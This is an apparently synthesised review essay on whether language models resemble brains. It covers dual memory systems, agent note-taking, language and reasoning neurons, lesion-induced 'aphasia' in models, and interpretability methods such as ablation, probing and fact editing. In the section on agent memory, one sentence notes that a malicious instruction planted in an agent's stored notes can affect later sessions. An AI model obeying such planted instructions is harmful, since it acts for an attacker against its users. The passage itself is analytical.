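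The researchers then gave the model "oracle retrieval", placing at least one relevant training document in its context for each question, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The model then performed very well on the codebooks and on reversals of facts about 1,000 invented entities. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not substantially improve performance. Retrieval also helped agents in mazes reach objects that had never been destinations during training, but they still performed far worse than with familiar destinations. The benefit was small in a dataset that offered little practice in using context.

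These experiments are good evidence that a store of past experiences *can* help, and the evidence comes from artificial networks rather than brains. But the experiments use an oracle to supply the relevant memory, which deliberately leaves out the problem of finding that memory among everything else a real system has stored.

In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) tested a more brain-like design in which the fast system is a second network with sparse activity. The slow network was an image classifier that had already learned, for example, that beavers and dolphins are aquatic mammals. The researchers then introduced new kinds, such as otters and seals, one at a time. The fast network learned to adjust signals inside the slow one, whose weights stayed fixed. On average, accuracy on a new kind fell by at most 4.6 percentage points from its peak, compared with 16 points when the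 researchers kept training the slow network instead.

The final accuracy was about 78 percent either way, because the system that forgot less had also learned less. A much simpler method beat both, reaching about 81 percent and losing only 2.3 points. It kept the slow network fixed, stored the average of its activity for each class and assigned each new image to the nearest average. Protection from forgetting therefore doesn't require anything much like a hippocampus. Most of the protection here came from freezing the old weights and learning the new material elsewhere.

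Adding inferences to the training data can also remedy the failures of fine-tuning, without a second memory. In the experiments with Gemini, Lampinen and colleagues asked a model for rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then worked as well as putting the data in the prompt, and often better. Of everything in these studies, this method comes closest to the brain's transfer from fast to slow memory, because the model draws inferences in context and training on them then changes the weights. Unlike retrieval, it requires someone to guess in advance which inferences will be useful.

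### Are retrieved notes a form of memory?

Many AI agents now save notes during one session and retrieve them in another. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that people mistake this for learning. They compare the notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner reads it, whereas a lesson someone has absorbed is always available. They cite the theory of complementary learning systems in support, so we should check how much of their argument holds without it.

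Their main result is a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts, any two of which may have to be combined, which makes $N=k(k-1)/2$ pairs. An agent with fixed weights has notes on $n$ solved pairs and always gets those right. On the others, its accuracy is at most $a$. Its overall accuracy is then at most

$$\frac{n}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)a,$$

so to reach a target $T$ above $a$ it needs notes on at least

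$$n\ge N\,\frac{T-a}{1-a}$$

pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $a$ is 60 percent and the target is 90 percent, the agent needs notes on 3,713 of them. Twice as many concepts would require about four times as many notes. An agent that learned the rule for combining concepts in its weights would need a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, which may be far fewer.

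The theorem doesn't use any fact about brains. It depends on $a$ staying below the target, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If the model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples, $a$ rises and the disadvantage disappears. The theorem also assumes a learner that finds the rule, and the failed reversals after fine-tuning show that ordinary training doesn't reliably find it. The researchers report no experiment on leading models that gives both approaches equal computing power.

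Two further claims don't depend on neuroscience. An agent that only takes notes has, by definition, the same weights at the end as at the beginning. And if an attacker gets a malicious instruction into the notes, it can affect later sessions. Xu and colleagues use the brain theory when they describe expertise as a reorganization of knowledge in the neocortex, and when they recommend combining retrieval with a separate process that turns selected experiences into weight changes. That recommendation could be right, but its support has to come from the theorem and from experiments.

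The brain theory gives little support to the claim in the title. McClelland and colleagues treated the hippocampus as a memory system in its own right, and nobody says that a person who needs the hippocampus to remember yesterday doesn't truly remember it. If the notes correspond to the hippocampus, they are memory too. Xu and colleagues also list external stores as "episodic" memory in their classification. They do show that notes alone don't change the model's abilities when the notes are absent. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't need the phrase "true memory".

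### What is left of the two-memories argument

The argument for two memory systems is that fast learning in a single network overwrites old knowledge. This claim came from artificial networks, and anyone can check it with four units and some arithmetic, so findings about the brain add little support for it. The brain does show that a fast store, a slow store and replay between them can work over a lifetime.

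Even a language model that developers keep training doesn't necessarily need the same arrangement. They can mix old examples with the new ones, limit changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or keep new material in separate adapters. The argument supports, at most, the claim that a system that must keep learning needs *some* way to stop new learning from damaging old knowledge.

Language models adapt quickly to a prompt and hold general knowledge in their weights, but concluding that they therefore have both systems changes what "system" means. In the argument's premise, the fast system matters because it keeps new experiences until the slow one can absorb them. A prompt's text normally disappears when the conversation ends, before the weights have absorbed any of it. While the conversation lasts, the prompt keeps its text word for word, whereas the hippocampus, on one influential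 theory, keeps only an index for reconstructing an experience.

A model with the brain's arrangement should show the gradient seen in patients. To test this, researchers could let a model collect experiences in a store for some months, train its weights gradually on a replayed mixture of old and new ones, and then delete the store. If the theory describes the system well, the model should retain much from the early months and little from the last few days. Repeating the experiment without replay would show how much of the effect depends on transfer between the two memories.

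## Do language models have specialized regions, as brains do?

The brain has separate parts for fast and slow memory, the hippocampus and the neocortex, but a transformer does not. Parts of the model might still specialize in other ways, for example in grammar or arithmetic, as parts of the cortex do. Testing this requires first deciding what counts as a region in a system with no physical layout.

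### What counts as a place in a transformer

A brain region is a group of neighbouring cells, but the feedforward neurons in one layer have no neighbours in any meaningful sense. Leaving out constant terms, a feedforward block computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\rho(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\rho$ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the neurons into a new order. Then

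$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{-1})\,\rho(PW_{\text{in}}x)=W_{\text{out}}P^{-1}P\,\rho(W_{\text{in}}x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\rho(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

The neurons in a feedforward layer can be reordered without changing the model's output, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This works because the layer applies the same function to each neuron's input separately. Each layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 of these neurons, and the fact that neuron 5,000 comes just before neuron 5,001 doesn't indicate that the two are related. The attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way.

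A component's depth matters because a layer can use only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Its type also matters because attention heads and feedforward neurons perform different functions. Neurons can also form a functional group if the same tasks depend on them, even when they are scattered over forty layers. Such a group would meet the definition of functional localization without being a spatial region.

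### Why related cells sit together in the cortex

Placing related cells side by side in the cortex shortens the connections between them. Suppose a million cells lie on a square grid, 1,000 to a side, and each connects to 100 others that respond to similar things. If those 100 are scattered at random, the average connection is about 520 cell spacings long. If they are the cell's nearest neighbours, it is about 3.8, or nearly 140 times shorter. Shorter nerve fibres take up less space, use less energy and delay signals less. A transformer's connections have no length, so placing related units side by side would not give it this advantage.

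Researchers can add the pressure artificially. In a topographic model, they give each unit a fixed position on a sheet and train the network on two goals at once:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\alpha L_{\text{space}},\qquad L_{\text{space}}=\tfrac12\Big(1-\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(r_{ij},\tfrac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\big)\Big).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the responses of units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The spatial term, shown here in one common form, is small when nearby units respond similarly. In 2024, researchers trained a small language model called TopoLM this way. It developed patches of units that responded more strongly to verbs and others that responded more strongly to nouns, similar to patches seen in brain scans, and it performed nearly as well as an ordinary model.

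This supports the idea that a preference for similarity between nearby units is enough to produce patches, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary language models have them. A patch also doesn't require much new specialization, since one could reorder the neurons in a layer of a trained model to put similar ones closer together. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, mention a later topographic model with groups of units that responded to different kinds of reasoning. Its designers hadn't tested whether those groups overlapped or whether the model needed them.

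### A language network in people and in models

The human language network is among the best evidence for specialized brain regions. Its areas are in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, and respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Neuroscientists find these areas in each person with a "localizer", a short scan that compares responses to the two. The areas respond weakly to music and arithmetic. People with damage confined to the language areas have serious trouble with language, but can still largely calculate, reason and infer what others believe.

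AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then ranked its units by how reliably they were more active for the sentences than for the non-words. They count 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the top 1 percent is about 1,300.

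AlKhamissi and colleagues then silenced the top units in ten of the models and compared the damage with that from silencing equally many random units. Silencing only the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1 percent silenced, Llama 3.1 continued "The quick brown fox" with a loop of "of An O", but it could still finish the sentence when random units were silenced instead. The selected units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. When the researchers used only a small number of units to predict activity in the human language network, the selected units predicted it better than random ones.

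Two other localizers worked less well. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, which in people identifies the multiple-demand network, a set of areas active in many demanding tasks. The other compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which identifies areas for thinking about other minds. Silencing the selected units did more specific damage than silencing random ones in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for beliefs. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and each ability was tested on just one benchmark.

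Calling the language units a region raises two difficulties. First, the units are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis by design, so which units are selected matters only to the extent that training has made the axes special. The rotation tests in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* suggest that training has done this only to a limited degree. Second, the damage from silencing the units may be too broad. It leaves a model unable to do any task in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, whereas many people with aphasia can still do arithmetic. A model that produces loops of fragments may have lost something that all its processing needs. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which removing a handful of critical neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise.

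### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Han and colleagues avoided the first difficulty by studying feedforward neurons, in six larger models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". They estimated the importance of neuron $i$ as

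$$(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its activations on the two versions and $m$ is the model's preference for the first answer over the second. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between "keys" and "key" and also affects the choice of verb.

For each task they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or about 2,000 in a model with two million. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains, which is about 460 and 120 shared neurons for sets of 2,000. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*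 (2025) reports this kind of overlap within grammar.

To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their values during a different task. They set each neuron to the value it would have had for the other version of the problem. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
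|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation between language and reasoning is much clearer here than in the localizer study, probably because the method selects only neurons that affect the choice between two grammatical forms, rather than all the neurons a model needs to process a sentence. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

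Some of the damage comes from the method, because the altered neurons carry information that favours the wrong answer. In one model, replacing their activations with averages lowered accuracy within a domain by 8.0 points rather than 32.9 for formal reasoning, and by 1.8 rather than 14.9 for physical reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell even less, so the specialization remained, but the model seems to depend on these neurons less than the table suggests. The domains are also less distinct when less important neurons are included. With the top 5 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them.

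The tasks within a domain also resemble one another. Han and colleagues found that grouping tasks by the similarity of their prompts matched the four domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. But this control compared only the prompts, not the answers. Arithmetic problems often end in numbers, so neurons that make number words more likely could account for some of the overlap between arithmetic tasks. The researchers also repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and the rest but no clear division within reasoning, which fits their view that the finer groups depend on the model being able to solve the problems. This result doesn't rule out a role for answer-word neurons, though, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, and a neuron that doesn't respond to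 the difference between versions gets a low score whatever its function.

The neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were mostly in the same middle and late layers, while those for language also appeared in early layers. So the models have specialized groups of neurons, at least for these tasks, but the groups for reasoning are not separated even by layer.

### Lesioned models and aphasia

Broca inferred which part of the brain speech depends on by studying patients who had lost it. Several research groups now damage language models and compare the resulting errors with those of people with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If damage to different parts of a model reliably produced these two patterns, that would be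 evidence that the model has specialized parts.

Some groups study models that have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward block contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports that damaging selected experts reproduces both kinds of aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, with an ordinary model. In both, damaging the components most involved in learning from patients' speech caused more aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size. The effects were more localized in the model with experts, though the paper notes that this may be partly due to the router.

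The closest matches between damaged models and patients with aphasia come from searching through many damaged versions of a model. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged model with 278 patients who had each named 175 pictures. They added noise to one layer at a time, trying 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of units, with 50 random versions of each. For 97.8 percent of patients, at least one version matched the patient's number of responses in six or more of seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words.

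A good match is less surprising when there are so many versions to choose from. When Yang and colleagues drew only five settings at random, one of them matched 35 percent of patients on average. Five artificial profiles, made by drawing each category's count independently, matched 26 percent. So the way errors occur together in the model helps, but most of the success comes from searching through many settings. The model matched patients about equally well when the noise was confined to units that a localizer had picked out, so the result doesn't depend on targeting a language region. The model rarely replaced a word with a similar-sounding real one, as in "pair" for "pear". Such errors made up at most 8 percent of its responses on average, even in the most susceptible layer, compared with 38 percent in patients who mainly make this error.

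*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search guided by a classifier that distinguishes types of aphasia from healthy speech and from machine-made nonsense. The procedure silences each attention head alone and ranks the heads by how aphasic the output becomes. It then silences them together, adding one at a time in that order, until the classifier labels the output as the target type of aphasia, and restores any heads that didn't need to be silenced. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with 90 percent of the classifier's labels. But the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably. This evidence also differs from Broca's, which was that damage in the same place went with the same deficit in different people. The searches select heads because silencing them produces the deficit,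 whereas the location of a stroke isn't selected for its symptoms.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Broca's method. The researchers damaged each type of weight matrix in the layers of five models with about one billion parameters, without selecting for a particular result, and scored the outputs for the symptoms doctors look for in patients. All the symptoms appeared, but in different proportions than in patients.

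| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetitive loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Experts also labelled a smaller set of texts, and found that 50 of the 306 from people fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 from models did. Damaging attention blocks had slightly but reliably different effects from damaging feedforward blocks. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

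The depth of the damage had a larger effect, though the two studies that examined it disagree about the details. Roll and colleagues found that invented words and wrong but related words came mainly from damage in the first half of the model, and that damage in the last 30 percent had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues found related-word errors mainly after damage to middle and later layers, and invented words after heavy damage to the last ones. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so both could be right. But a map of a model's functions isn't much use if it changes this much with the method. Roll and colleagues also note that in 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged a small network without separate modules and produced crossed deficits, in which one kind of damage impairs one ability more and another kind does the reverse. Crossed deficits in a language model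 would therefore not prove that it has two language regions.

### Brain evidence for either answer

Neuroscience doesn't give a single answer that could carry over to models. The language network is evidence for specialization, and so is the fact that different people's brains divide up other abilities in similar ways. But language doesn't have to be in its usual location. Han and colleagues note that some people have language mainly in the right hemisphere with no apparent disadvantage, and that people who lose a whole hemisphere early in life can develop nearly normal abilities.

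In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published a map of mouse brain activity that seems to show mostly distributed processing, with some specialization. Mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. Twelve laboratories recorded more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Visual processing was more specialized, since information about the patch appeared first in the classical visual areas and spread from there.

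The human and mouse studies address different questions. In people, the localizer finds areas that respond more in one condition than in another, and evidence from patients shows that language depends on those areas. The mouse map shows areas where activity is related to a simple decision task, which can include some the task doesn't need.

The human language network can be cited to argue that language models are modular, and the mouse map to argue that they are distributed, so choosing which finding to cite settles the conclusion. The citation is evidence only if the writer explains why a transformer should resemble the human language areas rather than the brain of a mouse making a decision, or the reverse.

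### From language models back to brains

Some neuroscientists reason in the other direction, from the success of language models to how the brain processes language, as Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) do in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. Linguists have traditionally had separate theories of sound, grammar, meaning and use, but many choices of wording depend on several of these at once. For example, "returned the book to her" sounds better than "returned her the book", although "gave her the book" is fine. Such choices depend on the kind of verb, the length of the phrases, whether the recipient is a living thing and what the conversation is about. A language model handles all this with patterns in one high-dimensional space, without separate systems of rules. Nastase and colleagues suspect that brains have converged on the same solution.

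Language models are good evidence that a system *can* produce fluent language this way. Han and colleagues reason similarly about specialization. One theory says that brains divide tasks among different neurons to save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalizes active neurons. If models specialize anyway, then a system can specialize without pressure to save energy. Han and colleagues suggest that specialization may instead keep different computations from interfering with one another. Neither argument establishes what happens in the brain, where saving energy could still be the main reason for specialization.

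The two papers also use models to support partly conflicting conclusions. Nastase and colleagues object both to dividing language into separate components and to separating it from the rest of thought. The first objection is compatible with a language network that uses distributed codes internally, much as Hinton and colleagues described modules in 1986. The second fits poorly with models whose language neurons hardly affect reasoning. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that formal aspects of language are a better model of the human language network than functional ones. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal competence as the computations that this network performs in people, and does not claim a one-to-one match between the network and a model.

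Brain findings can support claims about models, and model findings can support claims about brains, without circular reasoning, provided each piece of evidence is counted only once. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that brains and models both have some property, a 40 percent chance that neither does, a 10 percent chance that only brains do, and a 10 percent chance that only models do. A model experiment then produces a result that is nine times as likely if models have the property as if they don't. Later, an independent brain recording produces a result that is three times as likely if brains have the property as if they don't.

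| Evidence so far | Brains have it | Models have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Model experiment | 74% | 90% |
| Model experiment and brain recording | 90% | 94% |

Each result legitimately raises both probabilities. But counting the new 74 percent probability for brains as further evidence about models would be circular, because the rise came entirely from the model experiment. The calculation also depends on the starting assumption that brains and models usually agree. If all four possibilities had begun at 25 percent, the model experiment would have left the probability for brains at 50 percent.

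That assumption is strongest when brains and models arrived at a property independently, as bats and whales did with echolocation. Distributed codes did not arise entirely independently. Nastase and colleagues describe language models as direct descendants of the connectionist models of the 1980s, whose designers deliberately chose patterns over many units. Specialization is a better case, since nobody assigned neurons to physics or grammar. But the models learned from text that people wrote, and arithmetic, code and stories about feelings tend to appear in different texts. Some of a model's divisions could therefore come from how human brains or fields of study have sorted the material. The researchers also chose tasks to fit four networks already known from the brain, and many of those tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

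Han and colleagues propose using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people as they do it. This test would be most informative for a task that falls between the usual categories, such as guessing how someone will solve a mathematical puzzle. A model might group this task with formal reasoning or with social reasoning, and the scan could show that the prediction was wrong.

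## Does a selective, decodable or damaging component show where a function is?

A brain scan can show that an area responds during a task, but the area may respond without contributing anything to the task. The same is true of a neuron in a language model. Researchers in both fields nevertheless move from observations of a component to claims about its function, and Hu and colleagues arrange the ways this can go wrong under five principles:

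1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons or whole populations, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information the system uses.
3. Distinguish whether a component matters from what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and systems, and revise the original choice if necessary.

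Every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing a unit at its average activity did more damage than fixing it at zero, although both count as removing the unit.

### From selective to important

A neuron that responds strongly to one kind of thing looks like a natural unit of explanation. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more than others in image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

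$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that recognized handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network that sorted small photographs, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

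Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, explained much of this result by measuring accuracy on individual classes. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. The overall average hides such losses because removing a unit that lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class, and affects no other, lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts the largest loss to any single class fairly well.

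The strongest evidence that interpretable units affect a network's output comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 units in a late layer by how much silencing each one reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing that place. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

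| Units silenced | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Silencing the 20 top-ranked units hardly changed accuracy over all 365 classes. The researchers ranked the units on one set of images and measured the damage on another, so the result isn't an artifact of how they selected the units.

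However, this experiment started with the damaging units and found that they were interpretable, which doesn't show that interpretable units are damaging. Suppose all 20 units that matter for ski resorts are interpretable, but so are 280 others in the layer. An interpretable unit picked at random would then have only a 1 in 15 chance of mattering for ski resorts. Bau and colleagues came closer to testing whether interpretable units matter in a network that generates pictures. Silencing 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree area from its outdoor scenes. Turning on door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky.

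*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives less weight to experiments of this kind. It puts the average loss to a class from removing units at about 8 percent, and the loss in one extreme case at 50 percent. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) gives selectivity better support. It reports that suppressing the top 10 percent of a model's face-selective units harmed face recognition, and that pushing 15 percent of them toward "face" made the model report faces in nearly everything. But the model's designers had given its units positions on a sheet, so an ordinary network might not depend as heavily on one group of units.

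Silencing units also can't show whether a network had to become selective, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty for selectivity to the training of image classifiers. In one network they cut average selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points. In another, a milder reduction raised accuracy by more than 2 points. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that looking for class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to explain a particular network. The network that Bau and colleagues studied had learned to use its snow detector to recognize ski resorts, even though a network that never had one can recognize them some other way.

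The evidence for language is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which silencing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than silencing less selective ones, and another in which silencing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to report which way a pattern was moving with an eye movement. They recorded from MT, an area that responds to motion, and from LIP, an area whose activity builds up during a decision as if it were adding up the evidence. They scored how well each cell's activity predicted the monkey's choice, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfectly. They then silenced each area with a drug.

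| Area | Average link to the monkey's choice | Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP looked more involved in the decision, but the monkeys could do the task without it. The drug certainly worked in LIP, because it made the same monkeys less likely to choose targets on the affected side when they were free to pick either. Other areas might have taken over so quickly that no loss appeared. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they allow that LIP may contribute alongside other areas that make it unnecessary for this task.

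### From decodable to used

A researcher can look for information in whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons, usually with a probe. By the second principle, however, the probe may find information that nothing else in the system uses. For example, a layer's activity might consist of two numbers, one for the sentiment of a sentence and one for its tense, with the next layer using only the first. A probe could then decode tense perfectly, even though deleting the second number would not change the network's output.

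Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) used behavior to separate information that people use in vision from information that is only decodable. They trained decoders to tell categories of objects apart from brain scans, then tested whether the decoders predicted how people categorized the same objects. If people rely on a pattern of activity, they should find it easier to classify objects whose activity patterns lie far from the decoder's category boundary. Category was decodable throughout much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted behavior. This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, though it is still a correlation.

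Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found the same gap in language models. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on versions of a task in which a grammatical property, such as tense, could not help with the answer. Probes could often still decode the property. Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with, so it was left over from earlier training rather than required by the task.

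Elazar and colleagues went further and deleted the information. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w$, one can remove that direction from an activation vector $h$ by computing

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure removes that direction too and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. The researchers then tested whether the model had become worse at predicting words, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could detect a property did not reliably indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

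Deleting a property can also remove other information that shares the same directions, which makes the property look more important than it is. Deletion can also leave traces that a later layer uses in a nonlinear way, which makes the property look less important than it is. Changing the property is a more specific test than deleting it. If a model uses whether the subject is singular or plural to choose a verb, switching the activity from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are" without changing the rest of the sentence.

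### From damaging to responsible

If a function fails when a component is removed, the component matters to that function in some way. By the third principle, this doesn't establish the component's role, even though it seems to be the most direct evidence for localization. Songbirds are an example of how large the difference can be between showing that a component matters and showing what it does.

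Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small area in the zebra finch brain that sends signals to the song-producing area HVC. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of a young bird. Other birds, whose Nif was permanently destroyed, resumed singing two days later with songs much like their old ones. They had not sung in between, so they couldn't have relearned the song through practice. The breakdown under the drug therefore doesn't by itself show that Nif helps to produce the song.

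To find out why, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's resting activity dropped at once, then returned over several hours. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal. In a simulation, cells that had lost Nif's input no longer reached the threshold for firing, so activity died out partway through the song. The simulated song recovered once the cells adjusted their sensitivity. So HVC probably generates the song, but temporarily fails when it suddenly loses a signal it normally receives.

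The same researchers found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with a drug ruined the timing. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of those rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. In both species, sudden silencing made an area seem more necessary than it was.

Experiments on language models can produce the opposite error. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and found that later components often made up for part of the loss. The amount of compensation varied between inputs and occasionally exceeded the head's original contribution. A model's weights stay fixed during such an experiment, so the model cannot adapt over days as HVC did. The compensation happens within the same forward pass.

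Part of the repair comes from arithmetic. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it rescales the residual stream, roughly by dividing the vector by its length. Suppose one head adds 2 in the direction of the right answer, other components add another 2, and the stream also has 3 in an unrelated direction. The vector is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the score for the right answer is 4/5, or 0.8. The head contributes half of that, 0.4. Without the head, the vector is (2, 3), its length is about 3.6, and the score is about 0.55. Removing the head therefore lowers the score by only about 0.25, even though no other component compensates for the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling accounts for some of the repair and that small groups of neurons account for some of the rest.

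The effect of damaging a component can therefore be larger or smaller than the component's normal contribution, and even knowing the size of that contribution would not show what the component does. Hu and colleagues recommend testing this by stating the operation it supposedly performs and predicting which errors damage should cause, where in the system they should appear, and what should remain unaffected. For example, if Nif generated the timing of the song, the birds should not have recovered their old timing without it.

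### From located to editable

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To locate a fact, they gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored the original activation at a single place in the network. The effect of that place is

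$$P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, one place restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise}).$$

The effect for feedforward blocks was largest in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then made a small change to the weights of one of these blocks so that the model would give a different fact about the subject. The edits generally worked, including on rephrased prompts, which seemed to confirm the location.

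Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where a fact can be edited in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at many layers and compared each edit's success with how strongly tracing had pointed to that layer. The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. Researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little sign of it.

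This is less strange given that a transformer adds up the contributions of its layers. Suppose the block in layer 17 adds 3 to the score for Seattle. An edit to layer 5 that adds 5 to the score for Portland will make the model answer "Portland", even though layer 17 still adds 3 to the score for Seattle. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can override the answer.

Electrical stimulation of the brain raises the same problem. Katz and colleagues found that silencing LIP did not impair monkeys' decisions about motion, although they mention an earlier study in which stimulating LIP influenced such decisions. They point out that stimulation also activates areas connected to the target. Stimulating an area may therefore change a decision that doesn't normally depend on that area.

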